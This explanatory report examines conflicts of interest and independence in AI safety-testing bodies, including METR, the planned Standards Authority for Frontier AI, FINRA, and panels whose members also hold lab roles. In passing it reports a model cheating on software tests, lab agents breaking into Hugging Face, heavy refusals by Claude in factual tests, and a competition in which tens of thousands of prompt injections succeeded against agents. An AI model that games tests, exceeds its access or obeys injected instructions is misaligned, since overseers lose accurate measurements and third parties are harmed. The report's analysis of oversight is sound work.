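# Conflicts of Interest in Shared AI Safety-Testing Bodies, and What Structural Separation Does for Their Independence

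## What is a shared AI testing body, and what counts as a conflict of interest?

AI companies, also called labs, test their own models and increasingly let outsiders test them too. An evaluator is an organisation or person outside the company that tests a model or assesses the company's safety practices. A shared testing body does this for several companies, sets the tests, or certifies the testers. Many of these outsiders depend on money, staff or access to unreleased models from the companies they test, so anyone who relies on the results has reason to ask how much that dependence matters.

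In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating on software tasks at the highest rate yet recorded for a publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR then had to decide how to word a bad result about a company whose permission it needs to test the next unreleased model. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post about the results, which METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post.

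METR reported that the model cheated. It also refused to vouch for its own estimate of how long a task the model could complete, which ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending on how METR treated the cheating. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that METR spent a good part of its short summary on reassurance. METR said OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, and took this as a good sign about the company's safety practices. That argument may well be right, but readers can't tell whether METR would have given it as much space if it never needed anything from OpenAI again.

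### Defining a conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine and builds on the work of the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. His *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) separates a professional's primary interest, which the duties of the job determine, from secondary interests such as income. A US Institute of Medicine committee used this distinction in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defining a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment or actions about the primary one. An AI evaluator's primary interest is to give a correct account of how a model behaves to people who can't check it themselves. Its secondary interests might include the next contract, early access to the next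 model, a job at the lab, or the approval of friends who work there.

The committee considered most secondary interests legitimate within limits. It thought policies could reasonably focus on financial interests because they are easier to count and regulate than ambition or friendship, not because they are more corrupting. It also cited research suggesting that even small gifts can sway a decision, sometimes without the recipient noticing.

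An interest is not by itself a conflict of interest. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* treats a researcher's training and personal interest in a topic as part of the job. By that reasoning, an evaluator who believes that advanced AI is dangerous has a point of view but not a conflict. However, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that ideology, as well as industry, could capture the field.

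Saying that an evaluator has a conflict of interest describes its position, but people in such positions often take it as an insult. The National Academies committee answered their two usual replies. Some say that they would never let money sway them, but outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Others say that critics should look at the decision itself. But most people whom the decision affects can't assess it, those who can may manage it only after the damage, and many decisions are close calls with decent reasons on several sides. METR's estimate was one such close call, because the treatment of the cheating runs alone changed it more than twentyfold.

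The committee distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties conflict and neither clearly outranks the other. For example, a doctor must keep a patient's infection confidential but must also protect the person whom the patient may infect. An evaluator faces a similar conflict when it has signed a confidentiality agreement and then learns something that the public ought to know. In AI testing, the two kinds of conflict tend to occur together. An evaluator may keep quiet because it promised to or because it wants to be invited back, and it may not know which of these is its reason.

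Independence in fact means freedom from actual influence, while independence in appearance means freedom from ties that would lead a reasonable outsider to suspect influence. A body with a conflict of interest lacks independence in appearance but may still be independent in fact. Medical policies often use different terms. *Policies on doctors' declaration of interests in medical organisations* found that 29 of 31 policies referred to actual, potential and perceived interests. The National Academies committee disliked the contrast between actual and perceived conflicts because it suggests that no conflict exists until somebody has acted on it.

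FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for AI systems, lost the appearance of independence, though it remained unclear whether its independence had actually been compromised. The research organisation Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2 percent. *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, published by The Decoder, reported that Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark only then, because an agreement had prevented it from doing so earlier. OpenAI had also seen many of the problems and solutions, and had verbally promised not to train on them. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on a held-out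 set that was still in preparation.

### Types of testing body

An industry self-regulator belongs to the companies it regulates, which also finance it. It makes and enforces rules for them, sometimes under a government regulator. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is the example in AI. An industry association also belongs to its members and is financed by them, but it usually provides a service and leaves punishment to others. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) offers the TÜV as a model for AI. If its account of the TÜV's record is right, industry ownership alone can't disqualify a testing body.

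A benchmark consortium pools people and money to write a common test. It chooses the questions and decides what counts as a correct answer, and the labs may then run the test themselves. FrontierMath came close to this form. Epoch AI led the project, more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and one of the tested companies funded the work.

A network of evaluators belongs to its members. The international network of AI Safety Institutes joins ten publicly funded institutes and has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces who did what in each exercise and finds that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data, but no document records it running a model. So a few members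 can make most of the decisions in a network even when no company has a seat in it. Private evaluators have their own group, the AI Evaluator Forum. Its AEF-1 standard of December 2025 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, and several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily.

Individual testing organisations fund their work in very different ways. METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and no gifts from employees of the leading labs, but acknowledges using "significant free tokens", meaning model use that the labs don't charge for. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour among other things, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. Both choose their own methods and negotiate much of the rest with the lab.

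Unlike other testers, which take measurements, an expert panel relies on its members' judgment. The organiser chooses the experts and provides any pay they receive. The panel decides the grade, and no lab has to act on it. In 2026, Forkast reported that one such panel gave no company better than a C-minus for its controls against large-scale or catastrophic harm.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government institute, owned by the state and funded by taxpayers, that chooses its own tests. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues list independence from AI companies and access to classified information as advantages of such institutes, and cost as a disadvantage. A government institute may still need a lab to give it the model. The types of testing body also overlap, since the AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders.

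### Five channels of influence

A test involves at least five decisions: which tests to run, how much effort to put in, where to set the threshold for a worrying result, how to word the findings, and what to publish. Thurnherr and colleagues divide an evaluation into three stages: developing, conducting and interpreting it. They add that these stages overlap, because an evaluator may be unable to interpret a result without knowing how the test was built. A tie to the tested company can affect the five decisions through five channels.

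| Channel | The tie | Steps at which it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company pays fees or grants, or supplies free computing | Choice of tests, effort, threshold, wording |
| Ownership | The tester or its staff hold shares in the company, or the company owns part of the tester | Threshold, wording, publication |
| People | Staff have friends, former colleagues or future employers at the company | Effort, threshold, wording |
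| Governance | The company holds board seats, selects the tester or approves its team | Choice of tests, threshold, publication |
| Access | The company decides which models and documents the tester sees, for how long and on what terms | Choice of tests, effort, wording, publication |

Payment is the source of conflict that people think of first. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an evaluator that needs steady work from the companies it assesses has a reason to please them. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that an auditor's reputation rests almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its assessments, so it also has a reason not to be lenient. The paper also notes that many experts on advanced AI hold shares in the leading labs. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit and that everyone else on the audit disclose any stake they have.

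Personal ties are harder to count. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some lab staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. On governance, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four evaluators in many cases let the company approve each member of the research team and choose which staff the team spoke to.

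Access may matter more than money for AI testers, because they can find another donor but not another copy of an unreleased model. NPR reports the clearest case of limited access reducing how much testing gets done. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to test the Astra model for five business days before its public release. It narrowed its assessment to fit, then got only four days. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days. Having so little time limits what a tester can find, even if nobody wants a flattering result.

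Adan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different approach. They classified twelve African evaluation projects by who designed the evaluation and who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access behind it. Evaluators who controlled the design but not these resources never got beyond partial independence. The sample is small, and the classification rests on published documents and the researchers' own coding, so the study is better evidence that lacking control of resources limits independence than of how much it does so. Adan and colleagues accordingly define independence more broadly than most. They require an evaluator to be free of undue influence from both the developer and whoever supplies the infrastructure, and to be able to repeat its tests and continue operating.

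The best evidence on wording and publication comes from METR, an evaluator that has described where pressure affected its own work more exactly than most testers have. In early 2026 it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might run out of control. Unlike in earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the public report. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could leave partway through without anyone announcing it, and each could redact its own non-public information. METR added that its need for good relations with the labs had affected the design of the process, including the silent exit, and had made it slower to contest redactions. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. An evaluator with no ties might well have dropped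 the same claims, and METR stands by its conclusions.

Contracts can restrict publication more directly. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes one that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information in their reports without the company's consent. Labs have real trade secrets to protect, but the facts a lab most wants to keep from rivals can be the same facts a reader needs to judge the risk.

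### Ways of separating tester and tested

Structural separation means that testing is done by an organisation that the tested company does not own, govern, select or pay. METR meets the payment condition, apart from the free tokens it receives. It does not meet the selection condition, because each lab decides which testers get access.

A firewall is a set of rules that keeps people, information, pay and reporting lines apart within one organisation. METR has a firewall for information about non-public models, which only the researchers directly involved know about and which they discuss under codenames (METR, 2026). This firewall mainly protects the labs' secrets. A firewall meant to protect a judgment would have to keep commercial considerations away from the people making that judgment.

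An independent panel is a group without ties to the tested company that makes or reviews the decisive judgment. A group with that power isn't independent if it has ties to the company. In November 2025, Dnevnik.hr's *On može zaustaviti AI* described a four-member safety committee at OpenAI that could hold back a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was also joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

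Recusal means that a conflicted person withdraws from a discussion, an assessment or a vote. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), anyone with a financial interest in an organisation takes no part in evaluating it. Apollo also turns down work whose pay depends on the result. A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for a company and assessing it, or the reverse. This gap reduces the number of available assessors, because so many experts in the field have worked at a lab. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a blanket exclusion of people with past ties impractical and undesirable.

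### Why outside testing became prominent in autumn 2026

At a 2024 workshop Rumman Chowdhury, who then headed the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said it was standard practice for companies to "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, and that a wave of admissions of similar incidents followed. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for independent testing and pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies, and the voluntary White House Accord added a promise of outside assessment. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI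 safety* (2026) that the companies also seemed to want to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI, told NPR that the independent testing field consists of only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

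## Can AI companies fund and govern the body that tests them?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the leading AI companies pay for a body that would test their most powerful models before release. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set one up without the government supervision he had proposed. Because the companies would found and pay for the body that tests their models, they could influence its work through both funding and governance.

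### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a process in which the body would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored above its thresholds as a frontier model. The developer would share the model for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would examine its capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and look for signs of deception. Labs would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved robust, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. If the danger were serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

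Hassabis argued that most of the money would probably have to come from industry, because the body would need world-class technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. But the need for money doesn't justify giving the companies a say in running the body, since a government could raise the same sum from them through a compulsory levy.

Hassabis did propose some protection against the labs' influence. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI developers, who let anyone download and modify their models. The labs would help develop the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own held-out tests, which the labs couldn't prepare their models for. Hassabis didn't say how many seats the independent members would hold or who would appoint them, and Fortune (2026) presumed that the labs would have seats too. He stopped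 running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the government to do the job itself, through an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could from its first day block a release. Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator.

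The Trump administration considered a regulator close to Hassabis's version. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The labs also had reasons to want one. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and a regulator with settled rules would at least have been more predictable.

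A draft executive order then circulated inside the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Some of the resistance came from the technology industry. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk each raised concerns with Trump about the plan for an industry-funded regulator and succeeded in stalling it, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Musk had praised Hassabis's proposal in July. The plan never had the whole industry's support, and some of the companies it might have covered helped to stall it.

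Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began holding working-group meetings in July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the main labs would have to create a safety standards body even if the government didn't support it. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

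According to 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't agreed on whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs some, but several members of the group doubted that it had the resources for all the testing that frontier models need.

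Certifying auditors may be the most important of these functions for independence. Even if the Authority took no part in individual tests, it could influence all of them, because an auditor the founders considered too strict might lose its certificate or never receive one. The founders would also choose the first leaders. The working group was discussing candidates such as former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, though it hadn't yet approached everyone on its list.

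Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the Authority's powers to act against a company that broke its rules remained undefined. By early December 2026, apparently neither the three companies nor any major news outlet had confirmed that the Authority had launched, although one news aggregator said it had.

The companies that signed the White House Accord, including all three founders, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If the Authority does not open until 2027, these companies will have chosen their auditors before it can certify any.

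### How FINRA works

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work in them and watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading. It is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. FINRA resembles the labs' plan in these respects, but what independence it has depends on several other features that the plan either lacks or leaves open.

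One is the board, where member firms elect some of the governors. Small, medium-sized and large firms have separate seats, so the biggest brokers can't fill all the industry's places. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that this majority can weaken through "composition drift". The public governors' conflicts of interest change over time, and the board can gradually lose sight of the public's priorities even though the seat count stays the same. The majority rule therefore works only if somebody keeps checking who the public governors are and what ties they have acquired.

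FINRA's fees also differ from payment for an audit because FINRA calculates them by formula, mainly from a firm's revenue, staff and trading. A firm can't pay less because an examination went badly, and it can't switch to a gentler regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. But issuers could choose among agencies, so an agency that gave a low rating could lose the next job. If the Standards Authority charged every lab by formula, it would avoid at least that pressure. It would still depend on the labs as a group, and three of them would provide much of its income, whereas few of FINRA's more than 3,000 member firms could hurt it by withholding money.

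US law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can punish FINRA for failing to do its job. Fortune points out that the SEC is the only US federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. A body that the labs set up on their own would have no such supervisor. A lab that disliked a decision could leave, and customers could keep buying its models.

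### What went wrong at FINRA's predecessor

Federal supervision didn't keep the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, from failing as a regulator. Until the mid-1990s, the NASD regulated securities dealers and also owned and ran Nasdaq, the stock market where many of them traded. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks almost never used odd eighths, such as three-eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. When newspapers covered the finding, dealers in several of the largest stocks suddenly started using odd eighths.

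Later that year the NASD asked a committee under Warren Rudman, a former US senator, to review how it governed itself. In September 1995 the committee recommended that the NASD separate regulating dealers from running the Nasdaq market and give the public a much larger role on its boards. The NASD moved regulation into a new subsidiary, NASD Regulation, in 1996.

That August, the SEC published its own investigation, concluding that Nasdaq dealers had gained undue influence over the NASD's regulatory work and that the NASD had failed to properly investigate signs of coordinated pricing. The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to give people from outside the securities industry at least half the seats on its boards, and to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. It later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it combined with the regulatory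 arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

It is hard to say how much the separation helped. Trading costs on Nasdaq fell sharply in 1997, but that January the SEC also began letting investors' orders compete directly with dealers' quotes, which would probably have lowered costs no matter who regulated the dealers. The NASD case is therefore better evidence of how industry influence works than of how well separation remedies it.

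The NASD's main failure was not looking closely at what the dealers were doing. It could protect them this way without falsifying an examination. The equivalent in AI would be the Standards Authority never writing a test for a dangerous capability. Christie and Schultz could find the pattern from outside because they had data on dealers' quotes. Outsiders have no comparable data on an unreleased model, so they'd struggle to notice a missing test, let alone show why it was missing.

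### The Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons

The AI industry already has shared bodies, but neither of the two best known can stop a release. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its founding statement, *Our purpose*, describes it as a place for companies to discuss AI safety and act on it together, and promises an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds. Advisers can warn the member companies about a bad decision, but the companies control the organisation.

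The Forum also pays for outside research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes a fund for researchers who develop new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. The companies and several philanthropists committed over $10 million to it. Since the fund mostly pays researchers to invent tests, a grant doesn't depend on the result for any particular model. The fund may still influence which tests exist, because researchers tend to work on problems they can get money for.

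MLCommons has a far wider membership, including chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers and universities. It became known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast hardware trains and runs AI models. The companies usually run these tests themselves and then review one another's results before publication. Rivals have both the knowledge and the motive to catch a dubious result. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark it released in December 2024, MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts and kept half hidden so that developers couldn't train their models on the official test.

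| Body | Members | Who governs it | Who writes the tests or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are founding it | Undecided | The Authority would set testing standards and may also run tests |
| FINRA | US brokerage firms, most of which must join | A board on which public governors outnumber industry governors | FINRA, with SEC approval |
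| Frontier Model Forum | A few large AI developers | Representatives of the member companies | The Forum publishes guidance, and its fund pays outsiders to develop tests |
| MLCommons | Many companies and some universities | A board drawn largely from member companies, with some academics | Working groups of members and other experts, which aim for consensus |

A wide membership makes it harder for one company to write a test that suits its own model. It doesn't help much when all the members want the same thing, such as a standard that most existing products can meet. The MLPerf speed benchmark can largely rely on rivalry because every chipmaker wants to expose another's inflated results, but competing AI companies may all prefer lenient safety tests.

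A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would use MLCommons for only part of the job. The proposal, whose authors include two former US government advisers on AI, would separate three functions: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing equipment, and running the evaluations. AI companies would not fund the definitions, but they would pay for the equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, and every evaluator could use it.

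That division addresses the costs Hassabis worries about, because computing is expensive and writing a definition is comparatively cheap. It may be harder to maintain in practice, because the software that runs a test often includes decisions about how many attempts a model gets and what counts as cheating. One such decision greatly changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone who pays for the equipment would also need to stay out of setting the scoring rules.

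### Rivals as testers

Musk proposed in September 2026 that competing labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had tried a limited version of this in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its in-house safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

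Both companies reported mixed results. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, so they made few false statements. OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong. A company that values caution could conclude that Claude did better, while one that values usefulness could prefer OpenAI's models. In a mutual test, a competitor's employee decides how to weigh caution against usefulness.

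Rival labs have the expert staff and computing power that other evaluators lack. They gain nothing directly from flattering a competitor, but they may gain from making its model look dangerous, and they may learn commercially useful things while testing it. Labs that expect to test each other repeatedly could also start going easy on each other to avoid harsh reports in return. The 2025 results show no obvious sign of either bias, but the stakes were low because all the models were already on the market and no release depended on the findings.

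Commercial disputes can interfere with this kind of testing too. Around the time of publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety tests and benchmarking. The testing arrangement survived, but it depended on the goodwill of a company in a dispute with its tester.

### Expertise, speed and lenient standards

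One argument for industry involvement is that, as the Council on Foreign Relations observes, the expertise needed to test frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. Another is speed. Hassabis suggested updating the tests perhaps every quarter to begin with, which few legislatures could match. David Robinson, who recently left a senior position on OpenAI's safety team, said that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other, but he was arguing against self-policing. In the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), he called the White House Accord "no substitute for hard law".

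Access to models is perhaps the best argument for a testing body that labs belong to. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that evaluators now have to negotiate access for each release. A shared body could make a minimum testing period a condition of membership. Hassabis's proposed 30 days would be a large improvement on the four days SecureBio got to test OpenAI's Astra model, if labs gave testers the full period. But he wrote "up to 30 days", and participation would at first be voluntary, so a lab in a hurry could offer less.

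None of these arguments requires the companies to control the body. FINRA keeps industry people on its board for their knowledge but gives them a minority of the seats. Labs could similarly lend staff to the Standards Authority, comment on draft tests and pay a fixed fee, while other people decided what counted as a pass. The labs might reasonably worry that experts who have never built a frontier model will write bad tests, which is a reason to consult the labs but not to give them the final say.

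Critics of self-regulation expect the labs to set standards they can easily meet. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that US senator Bernie Sanders called for binding international rules in place of voluntary industry standards. Bill Gates also said self-regulation wasn't enough, according to Stan. These are predictions about a body that hasn't published any standards yet. The NASD gives them some support because it shows that members can weaken their own regulator even when a federal agency supervises it.

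The German TÜV associations suggest that an industry may be able to fund and govern its own inspectors, since the factory owners behind them seem to have wanted strict boiler inspections. But a boiler explosion could destroy the owner's own factory, which gave the owner a reason to pay for an honest inspection. An AI company might not suffer most of the harm if a stranger used its model to attack a hospital. The attack would do some damage to its reputation and its competitors', so the labs share a reason to police the most careless among them. Whether that reason outweighs the pressure to release the next model quickly probably depends on how likely the labs think an accident is and how sure they are that people would trace it to them.

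Two of the three founders have said that industry shouldn't have the last word. OpenAI wrote in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, "not private companies acting alone". On 30 November Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One can read the Standards Authority as a stopgap until Congress acts, but if it works, Congress may feel less need to act. The founders' stated preference for regulation wouldn't prevent this.

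### The cartel objection

Two days before OpenAI confirmed its work with Google and Anthropic, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. CNA quotes him as saying that nobody disputes the need for guardrails. His complaint was about who writes the rules, who gets to take part and whose interests the rules protect. Cohere competes with these labs, which gives Gomez his own interest in the matter but doesn't make his complaint wrong.

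A testing body could disadvantage smaller rivals without acting dishonestly. If every frontier model must go through the same tests, the cost will matter far more to a company with one model and a small staff than to Google. The founders could also choose tests that suit the way they already work. For example, OpenAI could easily meet a standard that assumes developers can switch off a model after release, but a developer that had let people download its model couldn't.

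Hassabis anticipated part of this objection. Under his proposal, startups and universities whose models fell below the frontier would be exempt, and any organisation could qualify as a frontier lab by building a good enough model. The exemption would spare small companies the expense at first, but they would lose it once their models could compete with the founders'. By then, the founders might have written most of the rules.

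According to 李, the working group doesn't expect to include Meta and many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that open-source developers will have little part in writing those standards. Meta, however, may be content to stay outside, since Zuckerberg opposed new AI regulation. A company might well object to being excluded from drafting the standards while welcoming an exemption from the tests.

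Competition law raises a related problem, because the founders would have to discuss with their rivals how and when to release products. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and said people could see it as "moat digging". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, a lawsuit has already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The newsletter suggests that the White House Accord, under which signatories will meet regularly to establish standards, might in effect serve as Amodei's waiver. That seems legally optimistic, since a voluntary accord can't stop private parties from suing.

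The history of the NASD makes this fear more credible. In 1996 the Justice Department brought an antitrust case against 24 Nasdaq dealers over the pricing pattern that Christie and Schultz had discovered, and the dealers settled. The NASD, the dealers' own association, had been responsible for policing them. The case shows that a self-regulator can fail to stop collusion, though not that it causes collusion.

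Critics complain that the labs' standards will be too lenient and that they will shut out competitors, and both can be true of the same rules. For example, a requirement to employ a large compliance department would cost the founders little and barely constrain their models, but a small rival might be unable to afford it. By contrast, a strict test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could constrain the founders more than small rivals, because the founders' most capable models would be among the most likely to fail.

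Cohere has since agreed to outside testing on other terms. In November it signed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which commits companies to permit some independent testing of their models, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Six governments, including those of France and Canada, also signed, but Google and Meta did not.

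## What happens when one person serves both the tester and the tested?

A testing body could keep AI companies off its board and still rely on experts who work for them. A person or organisation has a dual role when they hold positions with both the tester and a tested company or its competitor. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took on such a role in September 2026. He advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that he would also join its board and the committee that oversees safety across the company. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on aligning AI systems with human interests.

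### Current, past and future roles

Someone who serves both a lab and the panel that tests it can vote on the panel's conclusions, but may have more influence before the vote. They can suggest which risks the panel studies first. They can bring in knowledge from the lab, which may be why the panel wanted them, but they can also take knowledge back. A lab that learns which tests the panel is planning can prepare its model for them. Colleagues may defer to the one person who has seen how the lab works, especially on technical questions that nobody else on the panel can check.

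Former employees of a lab may still own shares in it. They can sell these, as Ian Hogarth agreed to do with his stakes in AI companies when he took charge of the UK government's AI taskforce in 2023, but friendships and confidentiality agreements last longer. People can also leave with a low opinion of their employer, so outsiders can't infer from a past job which way someone might lean. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date quickly, so someone who left a lab in 2021 may get more deference about its current training methods than they deserve.

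The hope of a future job at a lab is the hardest conflict of interest to deal with because, unlike a job offer, it is hard to declare. It probably affects votes and wording most, since a future employer can read those. It can also influence people who have never worked for a lab and whose declarations of interest are therefore blank.

The OpenAI Foundation said Christiano would recuse himself in his government job from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Without the second recusal, he could assess a competitor's unreleased model while helping to oversee OpenAI's. But that recusal also deprives CAISI of the help of an experienced evaluator, and he still knows what he has learned there about how the government tests models.

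In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He doesn't sound eager to please the company, but he wrote this as he joined, before he had to help decide whether a particular model was safe enough to release.

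### Zico Kolter, OpenAI and Gray Swan

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release (Fortune, 2025). He has a full seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board but attends the board of OpenAI's commercial arm as a non-voting observer, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. He therefore hears the company's business discussions.

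When Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, OpenAI said he was also Chief Technical Advisor at Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup he had co-founded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which he co-wrote, shows the kind of testing the firm does. It describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to slip harmful instructions to 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded.

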